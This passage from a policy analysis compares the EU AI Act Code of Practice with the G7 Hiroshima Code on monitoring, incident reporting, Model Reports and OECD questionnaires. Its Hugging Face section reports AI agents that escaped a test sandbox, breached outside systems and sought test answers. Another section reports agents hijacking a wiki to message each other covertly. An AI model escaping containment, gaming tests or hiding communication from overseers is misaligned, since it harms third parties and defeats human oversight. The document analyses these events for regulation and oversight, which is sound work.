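| Do outside researchers get access? | Bounties are a suggestion | No rule | Yes, unless the model is similarly safe or safer |

### What monitoring must collect

Monitoring under Measure 3.5 lasts from the day a model goes on the market until the company stops offering it. Downloaded copies may stay in use long after that. The company must learn enough about the model's abilities, tendencies, tools and effects to notice when a risk it accepted may no longer be acceptable. It must also make its best efforts to collect information for its forecast of when a model will reach the next risk tier.

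Samwald and colleagues list 11 example methods, which fall roughly into four groups:

- hearing from people, through user feedback, anonymous channels, incident forms, bounties and talks with affected groups;
- searching software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for patterns of use;
- studying the company's own records, such as privacy-preserving logs, breaches of its terms of use, and reasoning that the model produces but customers cannot see;
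- supporting outside research, including public leaderboards.

A signatory must take these examples into account but does not have to use them all. If it sells its own product built on the model, it must monitor the model inside that product.

Monitoring that relies on complaints tends to catch problems late. Suppose the coding agent has started to write the faulty security-certificate code from the earlier example, and only 2 per cent of the organisations that lose service report it. After 20 organisations have had an outage, there is a 67 per cent chance that the company has heard from none of them (0.98^20). By the time 1,000 are offline, it can expect only about 20 reports. The company would do better to search public repositories for code that the agent wrote and test a sample of it every week.

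### Access for researchers after release

Besides the external tests before release, a signatory must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the model once it is on the market. They get:

- the most capable version on sale, as regards the risk in question;
- that version's chain of thought, if there is one;
- the matching version with the fewest safeguards, and its chain of thought where available.

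The company must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators, and it may give fewer evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards. It can provide access over the internet, on its premises, on hardware that it supplies, or by publishing the weights. It may use the evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and may not train its models on the tests without the evaluators' express permission.

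A signatory also promises not to retaliate by legal or technical means, for instance by suing evaluators or closing their accounts, because of what they test or publish. The promise holds as long as the evaluators:

- do not intentionally disrupt the service without permission;
- do not intentionally access or use confidential user data unlawfully, and collect no more than necessary if they come across any;
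- do not intentionally use their access for activities that seriously endanger the public;
- do not use their findings to threaten anyone;
- follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

The last condition could have let a company silence its critics by writing a restrictive procedure. Samwald and colleagues therefore specify that the procedure cannot let the company delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. If an evaluator tells the invented company on Monday 3 May 2027 how to make the general version write working attack code, the company can normally hold back publication until 14 June.

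The company may take longer if this is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk. This exception is reasonable, but it creates an incentive to repair slowly. Publishing a jailbreak is most dangerous before the company fixes it, so a slow repair could justify a longer delay. The AI Office would be right to ask what the company did during the first six weeks.

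The protection also covers only evaluators to whom the company gives access under this measure, so a researcher who finds the same flaw through an ordinary customer account cannot rely on it.

### The reporting deadlines

A signatory must send its initial report within a number of days that depends on what its model led to, directly or indirectly.

| Result | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
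| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company has twice as long to report a death as it has to report a cybersecurity breach, probably because an attacker who is still inside one network may quickly spread to others.

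All four periods start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, even if the incident happened earlier. A company must report even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. Samwald and colleagues write "days" here and "business days" elsewhere, so weekends presumably count. They allow later reports in exceptional circumstances but give no examples.

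The two-day deadline applies only when a disruption is both serious and irreversible. If the criminals in the hospital scenario disabled the hospital's computers for a week and staff then restored everything, the disruption would be serious but arguably not irreversible. The company would then have five days to report the attack as a serious cybersecurity breach. But nobody can be sure on the second day whether the hospital will recover its records, so the company should report within two days.

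The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available material on the model's role in the incident, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The company can later add two items that are harder to produce, a root cause analysis and any related patterns from its monitoring. If the company lacks some of the information, it says so in the report.

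The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. An incident is resolved once the company has repaired the harm where possible and has assessed and reduced the related systemic risks. The company itself decides when that has happened. If it waits too long, it only has to send more updates, so the AI Office should worry more about companies that declare an incident resolved too early.

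The company keeps the documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. Samwald and colleagues also ask it to record relevant information before an incident occurs, because logs may be overwritten or scattered by the time anyone looks for them.

### The Hugging Face breach

The best test of these rules so far is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* pieces the events together from both companies' accounts:

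1. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, and had switched off some of their safety filters. The test environment had no internet connection except through a utility for installing software packages.
2. The models found an unknown flaw in that utility, broke out, and moved through OpenAI's research systems until they reached a machine with internet access.
3. They inferred that Hugging Face probably held the solutions to the test. A booby-trapped dataset made Hugging Face's own data-processing system run their code.
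4. They took control of a server, collected passwords and access keys, and spread to several internal systems over a weekend.

The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* dates its start to 9 July, perhaps because it counts the escape from the test environment as part of the attack. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents.

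Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, and it announced this the next day. Counted from that finding, the five-day reporting period for a cybersecurity breach would have ended on Saturday 25 July. If the period had started when the attack ended, it would have expired on 18 July, two days before OpenAI knew it had anything to report.

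If OpenAI had filed on the last day, its first update would have been due by 22 August. OpenAI would have had new information to include, because in late July the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) listed four other platforms that the models had breached.

The public had to wait longer. On 24 July, executives at other AI companies were demanding more details, and OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date (Fortune, 2026). The 38-page report came out on 26 August, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026). That was 37 days after OpenAI had identified its agents. Action 4 of the G7 Code would have allowed this wait, and it would equally have allowed a wait of a year.

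### Did the duty apply to models under test?

The argument that the reporting duty does not apply is based on Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the European think tank cep, notes that the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal, while Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of models on the market.

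That describes only one of the two models involved. The law firm Faegre Drinker reports that OpenAI named both GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, notes that Sol was already on sale in Europe. The tested version of Sol lacked some filters, but under the EU Code's glossary a version with few safeguards is still the same model, so a test in July is hard to describe as testing "before" release.

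OpenAI has said that the unreleased model was mainly responsible, and the law is less clear about unreleased models. Recital 115 mentions serious incidents that come from "the development or use of the model", but a recital cannot override Article 2(8). Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, reports that a Commission official thinks the Act can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. This makes practical sense, because the exclusion protects work that stays in the laboratory. But Article 2(8) has no exception for escapes. Its exception for testing in real-world conditions covers planned trials, and OpenAI had not planned to test anything on Hugging Face.

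It is also unclear whether the breach was a "serious incident". Article 3(49) of the Act defines this as an incident that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The list does not include cybersecurity breaches. Samwald and colleagues give such breaches their own reporting deadline, but state that the Act's definitions prevail over the EU Code's. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and some credentials, which may or may not amount to serious harm to property.

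Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the breach reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Both points seem right. OpenAI had signed the EU Code, which covers the whole model lifecycle and explicitly mentions cyberattacks, and one of the models in the test was on the market. A company that had not signed the Code, and whose only model in the test was unreleased, would have a much better argument for not reporting.

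A company that suffers a breach of personal data must normally notify its data protection authority within 72 hours if people's rights are at risk, whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent.

### What OpenAI told the AI Office

OpenAI did report the breach to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, but neither side appears to have published the date of the report. On 31 July, a Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission "bilaterally" before their incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Since OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July and went public on 21 July, the Commission must have heard within about a day.

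This was well inside the five-day period, but a quick briefing need not contain the seven items of an initial report, so whether OpenAI met the deadline depends on when it sent the written report. A late report would have had few immediate consequences, because 25 July fell eight days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

According to Hardwareluxx, the Commission has since found both companies' voluntary statements insufficient and demanded detailed information from them. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, calls this an investigation and notes that lawyers contest the Act's reach. As of October, the Commission had not found any breach of the law.

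### Incidents that outsiders found

Two less harmful cases involving OpenAI's agents have caused more trouble for the reporting rules. In the spring of 2026, agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to each other, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Reuters found that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks.

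None of the deadlines clearly fits the case, since the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm. If taking over an abandoned website counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had five days to report it after learning of it and was probably late. If not, it may have had no duty to report.

It is uncertain whether OpenAI filed a report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* states that a Commission spokesperson confirmed one but would not say when it arrived. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Both outlets seem to rely on the same Commission statement, which included a warning that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". One of them may therefore have misunderstood which incident the spokesperson meant.

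In the other case, independent researchers reported in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. They believed the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI answered that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report. Euractiv suspects that OpenAI interprets "serious incident" rather narrowly, and the wording of Article 3(49) gives it some room to do so.

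Both cases show a weakness in counting reporting deadlines from when a company becomes aware of an incident. A company that monitors badly learns of incidents late, or never, and still meets every deadline. Anthropic, for example, discovered its April break-in only in late July, so a report within five days of discovery would have been on time even though it came three months after the event. Counting from the incident would be unfair to companies that could not have known about it, so the better remedy is to enforce the monitoring duty as strictly as the deadlines.

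### Harm in other companies' products

A developer sees even less when the harm happens in another company's product. Suppose a software firm builds the coding agent into a tool for managing hospital records. The agent's developer sees the requests sent to its model and the model's answers, but not what the hospital does with the code. If the tool deletes a thousand patients' records, the hospital will call the software firm, which may blame its own programmers rather than the agent.

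Under Measure 9.1, signatories must make it easier for such firms, users and others to report incidents, by telling them about any direct channels to the company or the authorities. They must also review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. None of this obliges the software firm to report incidents to the model's developer. Article 73 of the Act separately requires makers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but those reports go to national authorities. The invented company could solve much of this problem by contract, for instance by requiring business customers to tell it within 24 hours if they suspect that the agent contributed to serious harm.

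Even a company that hears of an incident may struggle to tell whether its model caused it. Investigators might, for example, recover an attack program from a hospital and run it through a tool that recognises 90 per cent of the code written by the company's agent and wrongly flags 10 per cent of other code. If the tool flags the program and the agent writes one in five of all such programs, the chance that it wrote this one is 69 per cent (0.18 ÷ 0.26), which is surely a reasonable likelihood. If the agent writes only one in 50, the chance is 16 per cent (0.018 ÷ 0.116), and the company could defend either reporting the incident or not reporting it.

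To find out whether the agent wrote the program, the company should check its logs for any account that asked for similar code before the attack. The logs will not help if the thief in the earlier example has stolen the weights and runs the agent elsewhere. Even if the agent did write the program, the criminals might have succeeded without it. The company does not have to resolve that question for reporting purposes under the EU Code, because an indirect contribution is enough.

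### Near misses

Samwald and colleagues define a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. If the invented company notices 20 linked accounts preparing an attack on hospitals and suspends them in time, that is a near miss, and the company does not have to file an incident report with the AI Office. It still has to take the event into account in its own risk assessment. If a serious incident happens later, the report on it should also include data on any near misses that are plausibly connected to it.

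By then the warning may be of little use to anyone else, because the same criminals could open accounts with another developer the next day. Action 4 of the G7 Code is better suited to warning other developers. It calls on developers to share attempts to circumvent safeguards with each other, though they may decide that sharing is not "appropriate". OpenAI has partly filled the gap. Euractiv reports that in mid-September the company disclosed further cases of misaligned behaviour and announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster.

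### Official guidance and common formats

The Commission has explained how to report incidents involving these models more fully than which incidents to report. On 4 November 2025 it published a template whose fields follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less afraid to report in doubtful cases.

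The Commission has also drafted guidance on what makes an incident serious, with practical examples. The law firm Freshfields points out that the draft applies only to high-risk systems under Article 73 and does not address Article 55(1)(c). Its examples may still help providers of general-purpose models by analogy. They are least useful for cybersecurity breaches, which OlarteMoure's summary of the draft, *How to report serious AI incidents*, does not include in its list of serious harms.

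The OECD has developed a Common Reporting Framework for AI incidents, which is separate from its questionnaire on the G7 Code. It also runs the AI Incidents Monitor, a public database. The European Commission says it seeks alignment with both. A shared format would let authorities compare incidents across borders, but it would not add a reporting deadline to the G7 Code or require anyone to report incidents.

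The monitor's treatment of the Hugging Face breach shows why authorities still need reports from developers. It has at least three entries for the same event, so counting entries would overstate the number of incidents. The earliest, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), mentions only Hugging Face in its summary and states that no customer data was stolen. An entry from a week later adds the four other platforms and states that data was removed. An AI system writes these summaries, and the OECD warns that they do not represent its official views. A signatory must review databases like this one when it looks for incidents, but it would be unwise to treat an entry as more than a lead.

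## Writing the reports, and how far one set of records serves both texts

By March 2027 the invented company has test scores, risk estimates, a safety margin and a list of safeguards for its coding agent. The AI Office expects a confidential file called the Model Report. The G7 wants a public report on each significant release, and the OECD asks companies to fill in a questionnaire on how they follow the G7 Code. The company would like to collect its evidence once and use it for all three.

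### What a Model Report contains

Commitment 7 of the EU Code covers the Model Report. Its core is the company's justification for accepting the risks and the conditions that would undo it. For the coding agent, the company might argue that the general version refuses to write working attack code, that only vetted security firms get the full version, and that its safeguards cut the extra harm from attacks on hospitals from EUR 50 million a year to EUR 12 million. That argument would fail if, for example:

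- customers began to run the agent's code without a human review;
- someone published a jailbreak that worked reliably on the general version;
- a thief copied the weights.

The company has grounds to update the report if one of these conditions is met, so wording them precisely makes the need for an update harder to ignore. A condition such as "if circumstances change materially" would be nearly useless, because nobody could tell when it had been met.

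Samwald and colleagues next ask for evidence, meaning all test results that help the AI Office understand the risks. The company must explain how it ran and scored each test, how hard it worked to bring out the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with those of humans, where that comparison makes sense. It must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have brought out everything the model can do. The invented company therefore has to report the EUR 50 million as well as the more favourable EUR 12 million.

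For each relevant test, the company must provide at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. An official can use these to check whether the company has interpreted its results sensibly, but five samples are too few to reliably reveal rare behaviour. If the agent cheated in 10 of its 200 runs on the hacking tasks, there is a 77 per cent chance that five random samples would include none of those 10. The official would need 51 samples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

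The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it might not if the first five look normal. The company must also hand over any runs that materially affect the understanding of a risk, so if its staff noticed the cheating, they could not leave it out of the report just because the random draw missed it.

The report also covers the safeguards and their limitations. It states the company's Security Goal and explains how far the company's security follows international standards or other guidance, such as the research organisation RAND's report on protecting model weights. If the company has replaced one of the listed security measures with its own, it must explain why the replacement works equally well. It must also describe how it wants the model to behave, including which topics the model should refuse. This description includes the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions the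 model receives before a user writes anything.

The company also includes outside evaluators' reports, as far as confidentiality allows. If it used no outside evaluator, it has to show that one of the two exceptions applied. If it used one, it has to explain its choice of evaluator. It also describes the access and resources that evaluators received, or arranges for them to tell the AI Office directly. Direct reporting is better because an evaluator is more likely than the company to disclose limited access, such as having only four days with the model.

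Finally, the company describes the techniques it plans to use to develop the model over the next six months, how later versions may differ in capabilities and tendencies, and which new safeguards it intends to add. The AI Office treats these plans as subject to change. The invented company wants to let its agent install code on customers' live servers in May 2027. On a narrow reading, it could leave this out of its plans, because a new permission is neither a development technique nor a capability. But its justification depends on a human reviewing the code, so it would have to list the change among the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

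A signatory must also tell the AI Office if its model brings material changes to the risk landscape, for instance through a much more efficient design, a new way to predict how models improve with scale, or a chain of thought that humans find harder to read. Such a discovery can matter more than the model itself, because other developers may soon make it too. Companies would be very reluctant to publish it.

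### When the report is due

The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market, which for the coding agent means 15 March 2027. The company can deliver it that day, so the AI Office may have no time to read it before customers start using the agent. The company may black out passages only if national security law requires it.

A signatory may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the Office believes it is acting in good faith. The invented company would then have until 5 April, or 7 April if Good Friday and Easter Monday do not count as business days. It must still provide an interim report "without delay", with its reasons for going ahead and any changes to the risk landscape. The interim report need not include test results, samples or outside reports. The Office might therefore have the company's conclusion for about three weeks without most of the evidence for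 it.

Updates follow a similar pattern. The company must finish the updated report before it releases a deliberate change to the model, but it has five business days after confirming the update to give the Office access. If the company confirmed its report on live servers on Friday 30 April 2027 and launched the new function on Monday 3 May, the Office might not see the report until 7 May. The extra 15 business days are also available for updates.

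A signatory can skip the routine six-monthly update for its most capable models in three cases:

- the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report;
- the company will release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk the company has identified.

If the company made no updates in between, its next report on the agent would be due by 15 September 2027. The exceptions are sensible, because they remove only the routine update. The company would still have to revise its report on a model if someone published a jailbreak for it, even if the model had not changed.

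Besides the report, Commitment 10 requires the company to keep a larger set of records, which the AI Office can request. These include detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its tests, its safeguards and, as far as the company knows, the products that contain it. The company must keep them for at least 10 years after release, which for the coding agent means until at least March 2037. It must also record its key decisions, though it may wait for a request before putting those records in one place. Gathering them early would save work overall, since the engineers who understand them may have left by the time a request arrives.

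### What the public gets to read

Under the EU Code, the AI Office must treat the Model Report as confidential to the extent that EU law requires. A signatory must publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the same condition applies to the Framework. It does not have to do so for a model that is similarly safe to an earlier one.

Action 3 of the G7 Code has no such condition. The G7 asks for transparency reports with "meaningful information" on all new significant releases.

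| Question | EU Model Report | EU public summary | G7 transparency report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads it? | The AI Office | Anyone | Anyone |
| When is it due? | By release | Only if necessary for systemic risk | For every new significant release |
| What about test results? | All relevant results, with samples | A high-level description | Details of the tests and the results of red-teaming |
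| Does it cover bias, privacy and fairness? | If the company finds a systemic risk | If the company finds a systemic risk | Yes, as examples of what to discuss |
| What may the company leave out? | Only what national security law requires | Details that would weaken safeguards or reveal trade secrets | No specific rule |

The G7 therefore asks developers, in a voluntary text, to publish more about safety testing than the EU's rules require. Article 55 of the AI Act does not require developers to publish test results. The G7 also wants them to explain a system's limitations and unsuitable uses in language that customers can understand.

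Whether a signatory must publish a summary depends largely on what "necessary" means. If the coding agent has reached the company's cyber tier, a public summary would help to reduce the risk, because hospitals and software makers need to know roughly what the agent can do in order to prepare. A signatory could argue that publication adds nothing because the AI Office already has the full file, but the Office cannot repair a hospital's software. The argument for publishing is weaker for nuclear or biological weapons, because the public can do little with the information and a malicious reader might use it to cause great harm.

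The G7 Code also has a gap, because it does not define a "significant" release. The new permission to install code would surely count as one, but a developer could easily call it a routine product update.

The largest developers tend to publish a system card, a public document on a model's abilities, tests and risks. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), for instance, states that the company publishes a card or an addendum with each model release. A good card could serve as both the G7 report and the EU summary. A signatory could also publish its whole Model Report, since Samwald and colleagues allow signatories to give the AI Office access through a public link. Few companies are likely to do this, because it would reveal their plans to rivals and the limits of their safeguards to criminals.

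### The OECD's questionnaire

A transparency report covers one release. To monitor how organisations apply the whole G7 Code, the G7 turned to the OECD, following a ministerial declaration in Trento in March 2024. The OECD piloted a questionnaire that summer and launched it on 7 February 2025, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

The first version had 39 questions in seven areas:

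1. finding and evaluating risks;
2. managing risks and information security;
3. public reporting on AI systems;
4. governance and incidents;
5. labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin;
6. research on safety and on risks to society;
7. human and global interests, such as health and education.

Each area relates to particular G7 actions. The first, for example, covers parts of Actions 1, 4, 6 and 10, according to the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*. Unlike the EU's Model Report, the questionnaire is mostly about the company rather than a single model.

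The OECD publishes the answers in full but does not check whether they are true. According to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check only that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. An organisation may lose its listing if its actions turn out not to match its answers, but someone outside the OECD would probably have to discover that.

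The first 19 reports appeared in spring 2025. They came from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but also from small consultancies and a school in South Korea. In September 2025 the OECD published an analysis of 20 submissions, *How are AI developers managing risks?* Its main findings, which the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises, were mixed:

- Large technology firms paid more attention to risks to society as a whole and had more advanced ways of evaluating them. Developers of highly capable models used capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards.
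- Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish model or system cards, while those that sell to businesses mostly gave information through contracts.
- Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few beyond the large firms used watermarks or similar technical tools.
- Several participants found that the exercise improved coordination between their engineers, lawyers and executives.

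The last finding is easy to believe, because a company that has to explain who handles incidents will notice if nobody does. It may also describe the framework's most reliable benefit. The other findings describe what companies chose to write about themselves, and the companies that volunteered are probably more careful than average.

Participants also objected strongly to any ranking of the reports, arguing that it would penalise honesty. This concern is reasonable, because a company that admitted three failed tests could rank below one that admitted none. But the participating companies that objected would also lose from a fair comparison, and the OECD created the framework partly to make practices comparable.

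*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), an outside study based on 24 submissions and a survey of people who work on AI, found that the submissions were not very comparable. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, one concentrated on specific models and ten mixed the two, so a reader might be comparing a company-wide policy with the handling of a single model. Many organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. They described their red-teaming but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show whether it worked.

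Bogen and colleagues blame some of this on the questions. If a form asks whether a company has a privacy policy, the company will say yes and may not describe the policy. They also noticed that some developers under the heaviest public scrutiny gave less detail, though they could easily have given more, and sent readers to their own documents instead.

### What two developers revealed

OpenAI and Anthropic both filed their first reports on 15 April 2025, and the two make an instructive pair.

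In 32 of its 39 answers, Anthropic did little more than direct readers to other pages, mostly on its own Transparency Hub. One question on information security had five parts, including how often the company reviews its security and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats. Anthropic answered all five by naming sections of the Hub. The few direct answers give modest but useful details, such as that all staff learn about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy when they join and receive security and privacy training every year.

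A company can change the pages its report links to. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, so a reader who follows a link from its 2025 report may well find a policy that did not exist when Anthropic filed the report. The report is then a poor record of what the company promised at the time, and keeping that record is much of the reason for filing a report every year.

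OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) has much fuller answers on risk and testing. For GPT-4o, OpenAI used more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries who together spoke 45 languages. It listed eight standards efforts it contributed to and explained how it tries to keep pirated material out of its training data. But it did not say how often the testers got past GPT-4o's safeguards, and it referred to "defined risk thresholds" without giving their values.

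OpenAI wrote in one of its answers that a model at its "Critical" level must have sufficient safeguards before the company develops it further. When OpenAI could not rule out in August 2026 that Astra had reached that level, outsiders could compare its partial pause with this earlier promise. They could not have done so if the answer had only linked to the current policy.

Another answer shows how little a general description can prove. OpenAI stated that it tests unreleased models in environments with restricted access, logging and security monitoring. Fifteen months later, its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The answer may have been accurate when OpenAI wrote it, but a reader could not have judged the danger from it, because it did not explain how the company cut test machines off from the internet or whether anyone had tried to break out.

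Overall, OpenAI revealed considerably more than Anthropic, but neither submission would let an outsider judge whether a particular model was safe enough to release. A Model Report must contain the evidence for that decision.

### What changed in 2026

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework in Paris on 28 May 2026. According to the OECD (2026), organisations now state whether they develop models, build applications or use other companies' AI, and can focus on the questions that fit their role. The new version has a simpler structure, covers AI agents and lets organisations refer to tools in an OECD catalogue. Many questions in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* now have boxes to tick.

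Tick boxes make answers easier to compare and spare small firms a lot of writing. They may also worsen the problem that Bogen and colleagues found, because a firm can tick "red-teaming" for either a two-day exercise or a six-month programme. Bogen and colleagues had recommended a mix of structured and open questions, along with more figures.

More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version by its launch. By the end of November 2026 the OECD listed 35 reports for that year, including new ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Many of the newcomers are small firms or users of AI, such as the Paris transport operator RATP. This wider participation helps spread good habits, but it has little to do with the most advanced systems, which the G7 Code was written to address.

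Participation is also patchy. At least nine of the 25 organisations that filed in 2025 had not filed again, although one, TELUS Digital, belongs to a group that had. Amazon and Mistral AI pledged to use version 2.0, but neither was on the list for 2026. Of the 21 companies that had signed the whole EU Code by September, only six have ever filed a report with the OECD: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere. Meta and xAI have not filed one either.

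### Where EU records can serve as G7 evidence

A signatory that has done its EU paperwork already holds much of what it needs to answer the G7. For the invented company, the 11 actions would look like this:

| G7 action | Evidence in its EU documents | What is missing, and which other EU rules help |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess and reduce risks | Framework and Model Report | Bias and privacy, unless the company judged them systemic |
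| 2. Deal with problems after release | Monitoring records, updated Model Reports, incident reports | Little |
| 3. Report publicly | Public summaries, if the company publishes any | Limitations and unsuitable uses; Article 53 makes providers explain these to companies that build on the model, but not to the public |
| 4. Share information | Incident reports and outside evaluations | Sharing with other developers and the public |
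| 5. Adopt and disclose policies | Framework | Full publication; data protection law requires privacy notices |
| 6. Invest in security | Security Goal and measures in the Model Report | Little |
| 7. Identify AI-generated content | None | Article 50 requires machine-readable marks |
| 8. Give priority to safety research | None, apart from hints in descriptions of new methods | No general duty to fund research |
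| 9. Address global challenges | None | No equivalent duty |
| 10. Develop and use standards | A note on how security follows international standards | No duty to help write standards; Article 55(2) rewards companies that follow European ones |
| 11. Protect data and intellectual property | Little, apart from any filtering of training data | Copyright policy and training-data summary under Article 53, the EU Code's copyright chapter, and data protection law |

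The match is best for Actions 1, 2, 5 and 6, which cover the same work as the Safety and Security chapter. From Action 7 onwards, the company has to use sources other than that chapter.

Action 7 is fairly similar to Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect its artificial origin, as far as this is technically feasible. Action 7 goes slightly further. The mark should identify the service or model that made the content, though not the user, and developers should try to offer a tool with which people can check whether content came from their system. A mark that showed only that content was made by AI could therefore satisfy Article 50 and still fall short of Action 7.

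The invented company has its own reason to go further, because it wants to find the faulty security-certificate code that its agent may have written. A mark identifying the agent would make the search much easier, but code is hard to mark because small changes can break it and programmers routinely rewrite it.

Action 11 corresponds to several EU rules, including the copyright and training-data duties that apply to every provider. The G7 also encourages companies to manage the quality of their training data to limit harmful bias. The Act sets detailed data-quality rules for high-risk systems but not for the models inside them, so the company would need separate records of how it checked its data for bias.

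On research and global challenges, the G7 asks about a company's priorities. The EU Code's introductory recitals encourage signatories to improve AI safety methods and share testing tools, but do not require them to spend anything. The Act requires technical documentation to include a model's known or estimated energy use, which is relevant to the environmental part of Action 8. Otherwise, the company would have to show a research budget, published papers or, for Action 9, projects in fields such as health and education. A coding agent that helps hospitals repair their software might be a reasonable example.

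### One test in three documents

The company still cannot send the same text to everyone. The OECD publishes every submission in full and tells organisations to leave out confidential information, so pasting in parts of the Model Report would be a serious mistake. The OECD also warns that filing with it does not count as compliance with other frameworks.

A better method is to keep one detailed record of each test and note beside every item who may see it. The cyber test of the coding agent would then appear in three forms:

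| Document | What the company writes about the test |
|---|---|
| Model Report | The score of 62 per cent on 200 tasks, the 15-point margin and its reasons, the methods of elicitation, at least five sample runs and any outside reports |
| Public report | The score, the conclusion that the agent has reached the cyber tier, the restrictions that follow and the limits of the test, but no working attack code |
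| OECD questionnaire | The company's general practice of setting tiers, adding a margin and hiring outside testers, with the agent as an example |

This order matters because the company can shorten a Model Report into a public report and draw its general answers to the OECD from both, but it could not reconstruct a Model Report from those answers.

### Do the two texts really fit together?

Researchers disagreed about this before the EU Code came out. Habuka and Socol de la Osa found high interoperability, meaning that the two sets of rules could work together with little difficulty. Schildkraut and Millar argued that the apparent consensus was an illusion. The EU Code's detailed procedure, which neither pair could take into account, strengthens both arguments.

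Habuka and Socol de la Osa were right about the subjects the texts cover. Under the EU Code, companies keep records on testing, security, governance and monitoring that they can reuse in their G7 reports with little extra work. Companies had begun to connect the two by 2025. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, a comment for the news service MLex, treats the first G7 reports as a sign that EU legislation was shaping how companies govern AI. Most of those reports predate the final EU Code, so they show companies preparing for the Act rather than following the Code's procedure.

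Schildkraut and Millar have the better case on what a record must prove. If the invented company ignored its safety margin, reported the agent's raw score of 62 per cent and sold the full version to everyone, it could still describe the test accurately to the OECD and call the remaining risk reasonable. Nothing in the G7 Code would clearly contradict it. The AI Office, given the same score, would ask for the margin, the tier and the reasons for going ahead, and the company would have no acceptable answer.

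## How compliance is checked

Under the G7 Code, nobody is responsible for checking whether the invented company keeps to its own safety margin. In the EU, the Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines.

### No inspector for the G7 Code

The G7 did not appoint an inspector or set a penalty for breaching its Code of Conduct. The OECD does not verify the answers to its questionnaire, and the strongest action it can take is to remove an organisation from its list. Some large developers never joined that list.

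Companies still face some pressure to comply, because journalists and researchers can compare their published answers with what they later do, if the answers are specific enough to check. Companies can also compare themselves with their rivals, though participants have resisted any ranking. Meta and xAI have filed nothing, and this has not obviously hurt their business.

Customers probably have more influence. A group of hospitals that buys the coding agent could write the company's OECD answers into the contract, so that a false answer about security reviews would be a breach of contract. But only large customers can negotiate such terms, and the contract protects only the buyer, while criminals may use the agent to attack hospitals that never bought it.

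### The Commission's powers, step by step

The AI Office does most of the supervision, but the formal powers belong to the Commission.

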